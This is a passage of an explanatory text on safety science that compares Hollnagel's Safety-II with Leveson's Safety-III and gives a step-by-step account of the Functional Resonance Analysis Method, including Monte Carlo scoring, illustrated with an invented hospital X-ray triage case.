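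Her charge is partly fair. The white paper's account of Safety-I includes acting against anything an organisation classes as an unacceptable risk, as well as reacting to accidents. But the label covers very different practices. Hollnagel and his co-authors group Leveson's own accident model, STAMP, with the Swiss cheese model, because in both an analyst reasons backwards from an accident to its causes. Leveson says her approach allows for feedback and circular causes, and does not assume that causes are linear.

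A survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, which Provan and colleagues cite, partly supports both sides. Most respondents in every country assessed workplace risks, which is preventive work. Most also checked compliance with procedures, investigated accidents and audited behaviour, which is closer to Hollnagel's description. The survey is better evidence about workplace safety than about aircraft design, so it also supports Leveson's complaint that Hollnagel generalises from one field to another. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, takes a middle position and argues that nobody should dismiss Safety-I just because people have practised it without the systems thinking behind it.

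Leveson's objection to the words "go right" is harder to answer. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, while it pollutes the river. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans with one serious error, then speeds up and reads 20,000 with four. Its successes have risen from 9,999 to 19,996, and its errors have quadrupled. If N is the number of cases, F the number of failures and S the number of successes, then:

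S = N − F

When the total number of outcomes is fixed, maximizing successes is the same as minimizing failures, so Safety-I and Safety-II have the same goal. When the total can grow, successes and harm may increase together. Safety-II is therefore a weak definition of safety, but it is more useful as advice about where to look for information.

Leveson also doubts that advice. She does not understand what Hollnagel means when he writes that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome. She says the difference between a driver who avoids a collision and one who crashes is that the first brakes in time. Investigators already know why brakes usually work, and need to know why the driver who crashed did not use them.

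Yet a case from the same paper fits Hollnagel's claim well. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This time the surgical procedure was new and required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor was unsure who was responsible, and the electronic record did not show this. Her behaviour was the same in the successful cases and the harmful one, but the surgery was different. An investigator who knew how staff normally prepared patients would understand the omission more quickly. Leveson draws a different lesson, that the hospital should redesign its handover, its records and its way of introducing new procedures, and both lessons seem right.

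Their deepest disagreement is about how much an organisation should rely on people to adapt. Leveson agrees that people have to be flexible and says that engineers keep them in automated systems for this reason, but she objects to relying on their flexibility in place of good design. Following Rasmussen, she argues that people can rescue a situation only if the design gives them information that something is wrong, an accurate picture of the current state while there is still time to act, and some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, trained operators tried to respond after the tsunami, but it had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, and without power they lacked working instruments and the controls they needed.

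In the X-ray department, an engineer could use these conditions as a checklist. Can the radiologist tell, without opening a scan, that the model has ranked it too low? Does she find out before the patient deteriorates? Can she move the scan up the list, or call someone who can read it? If any answer is no, the hospital should not count on her to catch the model's mistakes, however skilled she is. Many workarounds would then be a reason to change the design, as well as evidence of the staff's resourcefulness.

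Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III. It uses systems theory to design the whole system, including managers, rules and equipment, so that it stays within safe limits. STPA is one of its tools. She extends Hollnagel's comparison of Safety-I and Safety-II to include it:

| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety means | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | Freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable |
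| Cause of accidents | Failures and malfunctions | The same kind of everyday work that usually succeeds | Inadequate control of hazards |
| People | Mainly a liability | A resource for flexibility | Able to be flexible if the design allows it |
| Variation in performance | Harmful, so prevent it | Inevitable and useful, so manage it | Acceptable if the design stops it from becoming hazardous |

Leveson calls Safety-III "promising and proven", and cites aviation's low accident rate as evidence for the engineering tradition behind it. But aviation also has highly trained crews who adapt to problems every day, so its record is consistent with both her explanation and Hollnagel's. Her argument also risks circularity. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post about her workshop talks, she always attributes accidents to design error. This claim is hard to refute because,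 after any accident, an analyst can name a control that the designers left out.

Hollnagel had already answered some of this in the 2008 paper. He called safety by design a requirement for technology, but argued that it could not be enough for a whole organisation, because nobody can design people and their cooperation the way they design a machine. The white paper recommends combining Safety-I and Safety-II and keeping many of the existing methods. Leveson finds this frustrating, since Hollnagel spends some 200 pages of his 2014 book attacking those methods before telling readers to go on using them. But the recommendation narrows the dispute. Hollnagel and Leveson both want prevention and people who can adapt, and neither gives a rule for dividing a limited budget between the two.

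### Centralised control and guided adaptability

Provan and colleagues, who include Woods and Dekker, try to define the job of safety staff under Safety-II. They identify Safety-I with centralised control, in which the organisation decides in advance what is safe and then makes people conform ("plan and conform"). Their version of Safety-II is guided adaptability, in which the organisation still makes a plan but expects it to be incomplete and helps people depart from it safely ("plan and revise").

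Suppose the manager of the X-ray department learns that the radiologist opens portable scans first, although the rule is to read from the top of the list. A manager who relies on centralised control would remind her of the rule and audit the next month's logs. Under guided adaptability, a safety specialist would first find out why she does it. If the list ranks portable scans too low, the specialist could have the habit written into the procedure for every shift and report the fault to the developer. If the habit delays more urgent patients, the specialist should stop it. Provan and colleagues say that only some adaptations deserve support.

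The specialist would need unusual powers. The job includes helping managers make "sacrifice judgements", in which they give up some production to protect safety, for example by postponing routine scans when too few people are on duty. It also includes moving staff or equipment to where there is a shortage, and passing information between departments that do not normally talk to each other. Provan and colleagues warn that a purely compliance-based approach can widen the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, because staff hide their adaptations and managers respond with more rules.

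They present guided adaptability as an extension of centralised control, which answers part of Leveson's criticism. But they leave the hard part, deciding when to comply and when to adapt, to managers, specialists and front-line workers. They admit that their description of the new role is tentative and rests on their own interpretation of the theory. They found no compelling evidence that safety professionals in their present role improve safety outcomes, and they have no trial of the new role.

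### Why hospitals find Safety-II hard to practise

Verhagen and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II but find it difficult to use, partly because hospitals have little guidance on how to combine it with what they already do. They suggest matching the approach to the work. A specialised clinic that performs the same operation many times does well with strict routines and checklists. A team treating patients with several illnesses needs more room to adjust, and extra barriers may only add complexity. This is sensible, but many departments do both kinds of work. The X-ray department could standardise the steps for identifying a patient and leave the radiologist free to decide which scan to open next.

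Hospitals also struggle to turn descriptions of work into improvements. Researchers have produced detailed accounts of work-as-done, often with FRAM, but have not always shown that anything improved. Hollnagel advises dampening variability that threatens to get out of control. Verhagen and colleagues note that he says little about how to do this other than by constraining people, which Safety-II was supposed to move beyond.

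The amount of everyday work to study is also a problem, because it is almost unlimited and hospitals already have trouble investigating all their adverse events. Verhagen and colleagues recommend starting with topics that ordinary investigations have flagged as urgent. Someone investigating a drug error, for example, would also ask what was ordinary about the case, to learn how staff usually handle that drug. Doctors could also use their regular meetings on deaths and complications to discuss some patients who faced similar risks and did well. These cases are less threatening to discuss because nobody is worried about blame.

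There is little evidence for Safety-II. Verhagen and colleagues found few studies that developed a Safety-II intervention and tested it. They suggest that reinterpreting successful programmes might provide a first piece of evidence. For instance, a surgical team can use a checklist to talk through the risks and resources before an operation, as well as to ensure compliance, and these discussions may well be how checklists help. This is weak support for Safety-II, because the people who designed a programme may have had Safety-I in mind, and explaining a success afterwards doesn't test a theory that could explain any success.

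Verhagen and colleagues also think it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, which is the Safety-I measure. They would rather assess abilities such as learning and responding, perhaps with portfolios like those trainees use to document their skills. Such assessments could show whether a department has changed how it works. But hospitals adopt Safety-II to reduce harm to patients. If a hospital's portfolios improve for years while its rate of harm stays the same, it has good reason to doubt that the approach is working.

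## How a FRAM analysis is built, step by step

Hollnagel designed FRAM as a way to write down everyday work so that a hospital, for example, can learn from it. In his short handbook, *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018), he tells analysts to describe how people usually carry out an activity before asking why it went wrong on a particular day.

### Four principles

FRAM rests on four principles. Hollnagel says that FRAM, unlike most methods, contains no ready-made model of how a system works, but these principles are much like the assumptions in such a model.

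Two of them come from the argument for Safety-II: success and failure have the same source, and people's adjustments are only approximate. The online FRAM glossary gives a reason for the first. People choose an action for the result they expect, so nobody can call it an error until they have seen the result.

The third principle is emergence. In a 2013 report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, Hollnagel calls an outcome "resultant" if the properties of the parts explain it, and "emergent" if it can't be predicted from the parts or broken down into them. He argues that the variation in a single activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, but that several variations can combine to produce an effect out of proportion to any one of them.

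The fourth principle is functional resonance, his name for this combining. In physics, small pushes on a swing build up a large movement if they come at the right frequency. In FRAM, the pushes are ordinary variations in how people, machines and organisations do their work. This is only an analogy, since a FRAM model has no frequencies to measure. Variations can also cancel each other out, as when a fast colleague makes up for a slow one.

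### The four steps

1. Identify the functions, and describe each one by up to six aspects.
2. Describe how the output of each function varies.
3. Follow the couplings between functions to see how the variations could combine. Hollnagel's 2012 book on the method calls this the aggregation of variability.
4. Decide how to monitor and manage the variability.

The Swedish report lists five steps because it makes defining the purpose of the analysis the first step. An investigator of a past accident knows what the conditions were, while someone assessing a future change has to estimate them.

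### Functions and their six aspects

A function in FRAM is an activity that produces a certain outcome, whoever or whatever performs it. Analysts name it with a verb, such as "to read the scan". Hollnagel advises them to start with four to six main functions and to cover the whole activity before going into detail on any part of it. These are the six aspects:

- **Input:** what the function transforms, or the signal that starts it.
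- **Output:** the result, which may be an object, a piece of information or a decision.
- **Precondition:** something that must be true before the function can start.
- **Resource:** something the function needs or uses up while it runs.
- **Control:** whatever supervises or regulates the function, such as a procedure, a computer program or the expectations of colleagues.
- **Time:** a deadline, a duration, or a rule about what has to come before what.

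The Scottish study *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management of possible sepsis* (McNab, Freestone and colleagues, 2018) illustrates all six aspects with a clinical assessment. The input is the patient's arrival at the consulting room, and the output is the completed assessment. The booked appointment is a precondition, the thermometer and stethoscope are resources, guidelines are the control, and the time is a ten-minute consultation.

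The analyst classes something as an input rather than a precondition if it starts the function. The doctor begins when the patient arrives, so the arrival is an input and the booked appointment is a precondition. A precondition has to hold only at the start, while a resource has to be available as the work goes on. Some resources, such as blood plasma in a transfusion, are used up. Hollnagel calls those that are not, such as the skill to take a machine apart, "execution conditions". A control guides the work, so a guideline on what the doctor should measure is a control, while the thermometer is a resource. Time could count as a control, a resource or a precondition, but Hollnagel thought it important enough to have its own category.

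Analysts can still disagree about the labels. In an example from *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (Macedo and Pierce, 2022), programmers review a piece of code only if the quality control team requests it. The request is labelled a precondition, but it also seems to start the review, which would make it an input. Hollnagel does not think the choice is critical, as long as the request appears somewhere in the model.

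A coupling forms when one function's output serves as an aspect of another. The analyst gives the output and the aspect the same name, and the FRAM Model Visualiser, a free program, automatically draws a line between them. Its diagrams show each function as a hexagon with one corner for each aspect.

Every aspect that a function depends on must be supplied by another function, and every output must be used by another function. The program draws a red ring around any aspect or output that is left unconnected. In Hollnagel's teaching example, a cook making a cup of instant noodles waits two to three minutes. Some function has to supply that time, so the analyst adds "to read the instructions". An analyst who describes only inputs and outputs ends up with an ordinary flow chart.

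### The X-ray department as a FRAM model

In the invented X-ray case, the model gives each scan an urgency score from 0 to 100. The software puts scans that reach a threshold in an urgent section at the top of the list and the rest below, with each section in order of arrival. The radiologist has to read the list from the top.

At seven each evening she also starts covering the emergency department. She tells the analyst in an interview about a habit that is in no procedure. At seven she looks once down the whole list, and if a request form mentions something like sudden breathlessness, she reads that scan before doing anything else.

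| Function and performer | Input | Output | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To acquire and send the X-ray (radiographer) | X-ray request | X-ray image | Patient's identity confirmed | – | – | – |
| To rank the scans (model) | X-ray image | Ranked list | – | – | Urgency threshold | – |
| To skim the list (radiologist) | Start of emergency cover | Scans picked out | – | Ranked list; X-ray request | – | – |
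| To cover the emergency department (radiologist) | Emergency call | Radiologist back at her desk | – | Radiologist on duty | – | – |
| To read the scan (radiologist) | Ranked list; scans picked out | Report | Radiologist back at her desk | Radiologist on duty | Reading rule | 60-minute limit |
| To act on the report (ward doctor) | Report | Treatment started | – | Ward doctor on duty | – | – |

Analysts deliberately leave some aspects blank, describing one only if it seems relevant and they know enough about it. The FRAM website suggests letting any team member veto a proposed aspect, to keep the first version simple.

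These six are foreground functions, meaning that their variability may affect the outcome under study. The analyst assumes that a background function will stay constant during the activity. It usually only supplies something, so the analyst describes only its output. The X-ray model has six background functions. In the first five, managers set the thresholds and rules, managers plan the staffing, a ward doctor requests the X-ray, a nurse confirms the patient's identity, and emergency staff call the radiologist. The sixth, "to look after the patient", only receives something, namely the treatment that the ward doctor has started. Hollnagel calls such a function a drain.

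Six couplings link the foreground functions to one another:

- acquiring to ranking, through the X-ray image (input)
- ranking to skimming, through the ranked list (resource)
- ranking to reading, through the ranked list (input)
- skimming to reading, through the scans picked out (input)
- emergency cover to reading, through the radiologist's return to her desk (precondition)
- reading to acting, through the report (input)

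Eleven more start from background functions:

- thresholds and rules to ranking (control) and to reading (control and time)
- staffing to skimming (input), and to emergency cover, reading and acting (resource)
- the X-ray request to acquiring (input) and to skimming (resource)
- the identity check to acquiring (precondition)
- the emergency call to emergency cover (input)

The coupling to the drain brings the total to 18. Seven of these couplings start with managers, even though managers never handle a scan. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a similar pattern for an AI coding agent, where settings such as alert thresholds affect every foreground function.

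All 18 couplings are potential, and an instantiation is the set that is active in a given situation. If nobody calls from the emergency department, three couplings are inactive, because there is no call to act on, emergency cover does not draw on the radiologist, and she does not need to return to her desk. For this reason, Hollnagel insists in the Swedish report that the FRAM model is the table of functions and that the diagram shows just one instantiation. A fault tree has one fixed set of links, whereas an analyst can use the same FRAM table for a quiet evening and a busy one.

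### Describing variability

Hollnagel describes a function's variability by its output, since variation that never reaches the output cannot affect anything else. The simple description covers the output's timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and its precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise).

Precision depends on who receives the output. A precise output meets the needs of the next function, and an acceptable one is usable with some adjustment. An imprecise output is incomplete, wrong or ambiguous, so somebody has to spend time checking or interpreting it. The request "chest X-ray, patient short of breath" is precise enough for the radiographer but only acceptable for the radiologist skimming the list, who has to guess whether the breathlessness was sudden. Analysts who need more detail can describe an output's duration, force, direction or sequence, or whether it reached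 the wrong person.

The variability can come from within the function, from its surroundings or from functions upstream. All three occur in the X-ray department:

- The ranked list arrives on time but is imprecise for a few urgent scans in every hundred. The variation comes from within the function, because the model scores some images badly.
- The X-ray image sometimes arrives too late because the network is busy. This comes from the surroundings.
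- The report may be late because the scan was low on the list or because the radiologist was not yet back at her desk. This comes from upstream.

Hollnagel suggests that analysts start by assuming that human functions vary often and by a lot, organisational functions seldom but by a lot, and technological functions hardly at all unless there is reason to think otherwise. An analyst who accepted the assumption about technology for the X-ray model would record the ranked list as precise and miss the most important variation in the department. The handbook allows for exceptions and acknowledges that people often do not really know how software works inside.

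The Swedish report has a more mechanical procedure, which may help when nobody has observed the work yet. Analysts rate 11 conditions, such as training, time pressure and communication, as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable. Hollnagel tried this on a planning function at the Ringhals nuclear power plant, which had just merged the organisations of two reactors. Ten of the conditions applied to the function, and he rated four inadequate, so he concluded that its variability could be high. But under his rule, one inadequate condition is enough to make the variability "noticeable" or "high". Few workplaces are adequate in ten respects, so the rule will flag most human functions and give the analyst little help in deciding which ones to worry about.

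### Tracing a case of resonance

Analysts looking for resonance can begin with functions that have many couplings. In the X-ray model, "to read the scan" receives six, and no other foreground function receives more than three.

Last month the managers lowered the urgency threshold from 85 to 80, so that fewer urgent scans would end up in the lower section. On this evening, the X-ray of the collapsed lung scores 74 and goes into the lower section. The model's contract allows for a few misplaced scans like this. The image normally takes a minute to reach the list and would have arrived at 6:59, but the network is busy and it arrives at 7:04, still within the ten minutes the service agreement allows. The radiologist skims the list at 7:00, before the image arrives, so she never sees the request form, which mentions sudden breathlessness.

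The scan now has to wait its turn. If n scans are ahead of it, the radiologist reads μ scans an hour and λ new urgent scans an hour join the list above it, the number ahead shrinks by μ − λ an hour. The wait in hours is therefore about:

W = n / (μ − λ)

Suppose six scans are ahead in the list. The radiologist reads ten an hour when she stays at her desk, and five when she spends half her time in the emergency department. The old threshold sent two new urgent scans an hour to the top section, and the new one sends three. This example treats the list as a steady flow, but a real queue would be more uneven.

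| Conditions | μ | λ | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, radiologist at her desk | 10 | 2 | 45 minutes |
| New threshold, radiologist at her desk | 10 | 3 | 51 minutes |
| Old threshold, half her time in the emergency department | 5 | 2 | 2 hours |
| New threshold, half her time in the emergency department | 5 | 3 | 3 hours |

The new threshold adds six minutes to the wait if the radiologist is at her desk, and an hour if she is also covering the emergency department. The network delay mattered even more, because if the scan had arrived five minutes earlier, it would have been on the list when she skimmed it and she would have read it immediately. The 60-minute limit did not help because the software applies it only to scans in the urgent section.

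This is functional resonance, because no part failed and the result was far out of proportion to the variations that led to it. It is less clear whether it is emergent in Hollnagel's strict sense. Someone who knows the couplings can predict the three hours with one line of arithmetic, but checking the model, the radiologist and the network separately would not have revealed the problem.

FRAM does not require such arithmetic, and the handbook describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative. In 2018 analysts had to trace the couplings by hand, but a program called the FRAM Model Interpreter now does part of this. As Cambrensis (2024) explains, it starts with the entry functions and activates others in cycles as their inputs arrive. Before producing a function's output, it checks all the function's aspects, and by default it waits until every one is present. On an evening without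 emergency calls, the aspect "back at her desk" would never be present, so the radiologist would never read a scan. The analyst would have to correct this before trusting the result.

### Managing the variability

Hollnagel's course slides, *FRAM* (2017), list indicators, barriers and design changes as ways to manage variability. In the Swedish report, he says that an organisation should eliminate a risk if it can. Otherwise, it can put up barriers and also dampen the variability by reducing what passes from one function to the next, so that the variation continues but is better controlled. According to the FRAM website, analysts should also look for variability worth amplifying because it leads to good outcomes.

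A faster network would have saved this patient, but it would not help one whose X-ray was taken at 7:01. The hospital could consider these measures instead:

- **Limit the wait for every scan.** Any scan that has waited 40 minutes moves to the top, whatever its score. This dampens the effect of the model's mistakes without anyone having to recognise them. It stops working if the department falls so far behind that most of the list has waited 40 minutes.
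- **Call in a second reader** when the emergency department needs the radiologist for long. If that restores the rate to ten scans an hour, the wait falls from three hours to 51 minutes. It costs money, and somebody has to be available.
- **Repeat the skim** each time the radiologist returns to her desk. This amplifies a useful habit. The hospital should first check how many urgent scans she catches this way and how much time it takes.
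- **Track the longest wait in both sections of the list.** The indicator will not shorten any wait by itself, but it can warn staff before the patient deteriorates.

The managers could also put the threshold back to 85. The wait in this case would fall to two hours, which is still too long, and more urgent scans would end up in the lower section. A FRAM model helps the analyst spot side effects like this because she can trace the threshold's effect through ranking to reading. The model does not show how large the effect would be or which measure to choose. The measures above come from ordinary reasoning about queues and staffing.

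Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) reflected on five of their own hospital studies in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* and called the fourth step "significantly underspecified". They worry that users will fall back on containing variability, a concern close to the one Verhagen and colleagues raised.

In one of the studies, on surgical patients at risk of getting worse, the researchers sorted their findings under Hollnagel's four potentials and asked staff for ideas, which included roles that managers can deploy flexibly and software that predicts busy periods. Sujan and colleagues concede that such suggestions may be too general to put into practice directly, and the researchers did not test them.

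### Data and judgement

Most of the information for a FRAM model comes from the people who do the work. Hollnagel's handbook recommends interviewing them at their workplace, ideally with two interviewers, and asking about routine work rather than accidents. Some of his questions correspond closely to the aspects. "What 'signals' that you can begin?" should reveal the input, and asking what staff normally take for granted may reveal preconditions. Other questions are about variability, such as what happens when the department is short-staffed.

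McNab and colleagues held 15 interviews with 22 people, from receptionists to hospital nurses. They also examined patient records, including 50 randomly chosen out-of-hours admissions, to see how much the outputs varied. One interviewee on a telephone advice line said that the official algorithm was "only a guide", and described listening to a patient's breathing by asking the caller to hold the phone next to the patient. The algorithm is a control, and neither its text nor a list of completed calls would have shown how loosely it controlled the work.

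In the surgical study, Covid restrictions cut short the observations, so the researchers relied on two workshops and interviews with 31 people. This gave them less chance to notice what staff do without thinking and therefore do not mention.

The X-ray department's software logs would show when each scan arrived and when the radiologist opened it, which is enough to estimate n, μ and λ, but the analyst learned about the skim only by asking.

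If she had not asked, the program would not have warned her. Hollnagel writes that the method itself ensures a complete model wherever the analyst starts, but the check only confirms that every aspect she has named has a source and every output has a destination. If the X-ray model left out the skim, it would still pass the check, and the five-minute network delay would look harmless.

The analyst also decides where to set the boundary. According to the glossary, she should stop at functions she can assume are stable. But the program labels a function as background whenever she has described only its outputs or only its inputs, so the label shows only where she stopped and isn't evidence that the function is stable. The urgency threshold stays the same through a shift, so an analyst studying one evening can reasonably keep it in the background. An analyst studying a whole year should move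 it to the foreground and ask why managers change it.

McNab and colleagues' FRAM model had 14 foreground and 17 background functions. They left "manage staff capacity" out of the version they discussed with local clinicians and managers, because an improvement project was unlikely to change it. This kept the discussion practical, but their interviews suggested that staff shortages could delay call handling.

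Analysts must also choose which instantiations to trace. If each of the 18 couplings could be active or inactive independently, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Many of these are impossible, but the rest are still far too many to trace by hand. An accident investigator can use the facts of the event to choose, but someone assessing a future system has to imagine what could go wrong and may miss an important scenario.

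Sujan and colleagues add that analysts should decide what they want the model for. They use the term "computational FRAM" when analysts treat the model as a description of the real system, which they can refine and calculate with. In "reflexive FRAM", the model is mainly a way to get people talking about their work, which different participants may reasonably see differently. An omission such as the skim would be an error in a computational model, but in a reflexive one it might be what the radiologist points out when she sees the diagram.

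## Scoring and simulating variability

The FRAM model of the X-ray department has 18 couplings, and an analyst who has traced them by hand still has to decide which ones the hospital should deal with first. Hollnagel's four steps include no way to rank an output that is "too late" against one that is "imprecise".

Some readers of the analysis will also expect numbers. Slater and Hill (2025) write in *An "Intelligent" FMV, (FRAM Model Visualiser) for Estimating Probabilities of Outcomes* that human factors specialists consider numbers irrelevant to FRAM, while engineers do not take the method seriously without them. Patriarca (2017) gave another aim in slides for a FRAM workshop. He wanted a reliable method that other analysts could reproduce.

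### Scores for outputs and couplings

Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, give every output a timing score and a precision score, with higher scores for more variability:

| Score | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Precise |
| 2 | Too early | Acceptable |
| 3 | Too late | Imprecise |
| 4 | Not at all | Wrong |

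They added "wrong" to Hollnagel's three levels of precision, for an output so different from the expected one that the next function has to improvise. If T is the timing score and P the precision score, the variability of the output is:

OV = T × P

The same output can matter more to one function than to another, so each coupling also has two factors, aT for timing and aP for precision. A factor is 2 if the coupling amplifies variability, 0.5 if it damps it, and 1 if it has no effect. The variability of the coupling is:

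CV = T × P × aT × aP

Two couplings into "to read the scan" illustrate the arithmetic. The ranked list arrives on time but is imprecise for the collapsed lung. Its precision factor is 2 because the reading rule makes the radiologist follow the list. Her return from the emergency department is too late, and its precision is rated only acceptable, because she comes back with calls still to answer. The timing factor for her return is 2 because scans pile up while she is away.

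| | Ranked list | Radiologist back at her desk |
|---|---|---|
| Timing score T | 1 | 3 |
| Precision score P | 3 | 2 |
| Output variability OV | 3 | 6 |
| Timing factor aT | 1 | 2 |
| Precision factor aP | 2 | 1 |
| Coupling variability CV | 6 | 12 |

The analyst would look at the emergency cover first.

Patriarca and colleagues then multiply CV by e, a number for the conditions on the day. The analyst lists m conditions and gives each a strength s (4 for high, 2 for low, 1 for none) and an impact b on the function that produces the output (1, 0.5 or 0). The formula is:

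e = the larger of 1 and (s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₘbₘ) / m

Suppose the X-ray analyst lists two conditions, the emergency workload and the network load. On a busy evening, the workload has strength 4 and full impact on emergency cover. The network load has no impact on it, so e = 4/2 = 2, and the index for the radiologist's return rises from 12 to 24. Neither condition affects how the model scores an image, so the index for the ranked list stays at 6.

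Because this formula uses an average, adding an irrelevant condition can, oddly, lower the index. If the analyst adds a third condition that has nothing to do with emergency cover, such as the weather, e falls to 4/3 and the index drops from 24 to 16. The same thing happens in the study that Patriarca and colleagues use to demonstrate the scheme, on aircraft and vehicles that enter a runway by mistake. They list four conditions, one of which is disruption by events such as a blackout. Only disruption affects the controllers' display, so even at full strength a blackout gives e = 4/4 = 1, which leaves the display's variability unchanged.

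### From fixed scores to Monte Carlo simulation

A fixed score implies that the radiologist returns equally late every time. Patriarca and colleagues therefore replace each score with a probability distribution. For an output that the experts class as "too late" and "acceptable", the distributions are:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing ("too late") | 15% | 5% | 70% | 10% |
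| Precision ("acceptable") | 5% | 70% | 20% | 5% |

A Monte Carlo simulation draws random values from such distributions many times and counts the results. Patriarca and colleagues used 1,000 runs. Each run draws a timing score and a precision score and multiplies them together with the factors and e. The team set a threshold of 24, the index for an output that is too late (3) and of acceptable precision (2), with an amplifying factor of 2 and a scenario multiplier of 2. A coupling is critical if more than 5 per cent of its runs exceed the threshold.

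The radiologist's return has only 16 possible pairs of scores, so its expected share can be worked out exactly. On a busy evening the index is 4 × T × P, which exceeds 24 when T × P is more than 6. Pairs above that level have a total probability of 27 per cent, so the coupling is critical. On a quiet evening e is 1, and the share falls to 0.5 per cent. For the ranked list, using the distributions for "on time" and "imprecise", the share is 0.25 per cent on any evening.

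These shares depend heavily on whether the analyst counts runs that land exactly on the threshold of 24. On the busy evening, half of all runs do, and counting them raises the share from 27 to 77 per cent. On the quiet evening, counting them raises it from 0.5 to 6 per cent, which is enough to make the coupling critical. Patriarca and colleagues treat a situation worth 24 as critical when they choose the threshold, but count only runs over 24 when they apply it.

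The runway study has 24 functions, and three experts supplied the numbers. One coupling runs from pilot-controller communication to the pilot starting to cross the runway. The share of runs in which this coupling scored above 24 was zero in the mildest of six scenarios, 27.5 per cent in the next four and 77 per cent in the worst. Large jumps are to be expected because multiplying the scores can give only a few different results.

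After finding the critical couplings, the researchers look for critical paths, in which two or more critical couplings link three or more functions. Communication between pilots and controllers was central to the path in the mildest scenario, and the path grew to include more functions in the worst. The researchers recommend checking whether staff use full call signs and standard phrases, and whether everyone working on a runway uses the same radio frequency. These are sensible precautions, but the experts who supplied the scores might well have suggested them without a simulation.

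### What the scores mean

The scores from 1 to 4 are ordinal, so they rank the categories without fixing the distances between them. "Not at all" is worse than "too early", but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Multiplying the scores makes sense only if such ratios are meaningful.

The choice of numbers can change which coupling ranks first. The radiologist's "acceptable" return may add a minute or two, whereas an "imprecise" ranking can leave an urgent scan waiting for hours. An analyst could reasonably widen the gap between their scores by scoring precision 1, 2, 8 and 10, which keeps the categories in the same order. The ranked list then scores 1 × 8 × 1 × 2 = 16 while the return stays at 12, so the hospital would turn to the model first.

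Even the order of the scores is doubtful for timing, because the scale always treats "too early" as milder than "too late". In the X-ray department, the radiologist skimmed the list at 7:00 and missed a scan that arrived at 7:04, so a skim ten minutes late would have been better than one on time. The timing factor cannot correct this, because the analyst sets one factor per coupling, and it multiplies every timing score for that coupling.

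The scheme also scores each coupling separately, so an imprecise ranking does not make the next function's output more variable unless the experts allow for this when they score that output. A critical path is a chain of couplings that have each passed the threshold. On the evening of the collapsed lung, several small variations combined, and most of their couplings would have scored well below 24. The index could therefore overlook the kind of accident that Hollnagel designed FRAM to explain.

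The scores, distributions, factors and threshold all depend on expert judgement. Simulation makes the calculation reproducible from the same numbers, but a second panel of experts might choose different ones. Patriarca and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosa and colleagues (2015), who tried to reduce this subjectivity with a structured procedure for weighing experts' judgements. They also acknowledge that real data could help validate their own method.

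The 27 per cent for the radiologist's return is a share of simulated runs, not the share of evenings that will end badly or a patient's chance of harm. The index ranks couplings and cannot replace the event probabilities in a fault tree.

Patriarca and colleagues say they want to support an investigation and help people choose what to monitor, rather than produce "simple numerical results". Slater and Hill think consistent numbers are useful even if they serve only as relative ratings. Using the numbers this way is reasonable if the ranking does not depend on arbitrary choices, which an analyst can easily check by repeating the calculation with other scales and thresholds. A coupling that stays near the top deserves attention. Here the top-ranked coupling changes with the precision scale, so the hospital should not use the index to choose between the two couplings.

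### Calculating with the FRAM Model Visualiser

The FRAM Model Visualiser, the program that draws the hexagons, used to have built-in settings for timing and precision. It marked variable functions with wavy lines and used coloured bars to trace the variability downstream. Hill and Slater (2024) explain in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that users wanted their own categories. Several research groups were already exporting their models to other programs, including Patriarca's spreadsheet tool and one based on fuzzy logic. Hill, who wrote the Visualiser, stopped developing the built-in settings and let users define their own data instead.

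Each item of data has a name, called a key, and a value, which can be a fixed number or an equation. When the program runs the model, a function's values pass along its active couplings, and the next function can use them in its own equations. Hill and Slater (2024), in *How to Use the Metadata Facility in FRAM*, demonstrate this with a kettle. Background functions supply 1,000 grams of water at 20 °C, a power of 1,000 watts and a heating time of 300 seconds. The function "to boil water" then calculates:

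temperature = 20 + (1,000 × 300) / (1,000 × 4.184) = 91.7 °C

The figure 4.184 is the energy in joules needed to heat one gram of water by one degree. A later function combines the temperature with a three-minute stewing time and rates the tea "good". With twice as much water, the temperature reaches only 55.85 °C and the tea is rated "weak".

Users can also make a function's output depend on a condition. In another of Hill and Slater's examples, a function carries out plan A if at least 70 units of material are available and plan B otherwise. Equations can include random draws, and the program can rerun the model automatically, so users can run Monte Carlo simulations without using the scores from 1 to 4.

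For the X-ray department, an analyst could simulate the wait in hours. The radiologist reads ten scans an hour at her desk, so if she spends a fraction f of her time in the emergency department, she reads 10(1 − f). With six scans ahead and λ new urgent scans an hour joining the list above, the wait is:

W = 6 / (10(1 − f) − λ)

Suppose the program draws f at random between 0 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. The wait exceeds two hours in one run in six under the old urgency threshold, where λ is 2, and in one run in three under the new threshold, where λ is 3. A manager can compare these results, but not an index of 24, with real waiting times.

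They still depend on the assumed range of f. If the analyst also lets λ vary but draws it independently of f, the simulation would produce too few of the worst evenings, because a coach crash would both bring in urgent scans and keep the radiologist in the emergency department.

The choice of formula can also determine the result. In another demonstration, Hill and Slater connect Hollnagel's four potentials in a loop to represent an organisation that responds better as it learns. They give the triggering event a value of 1, and every other function takes the average of the values it receives, counting missing values as 0. The value for responding rises to about 0.9 by the sixteenth cycle because repeated averaging with a constant 1 pulls every value towards 1, and the calculation uses no information about what anyone has learned.

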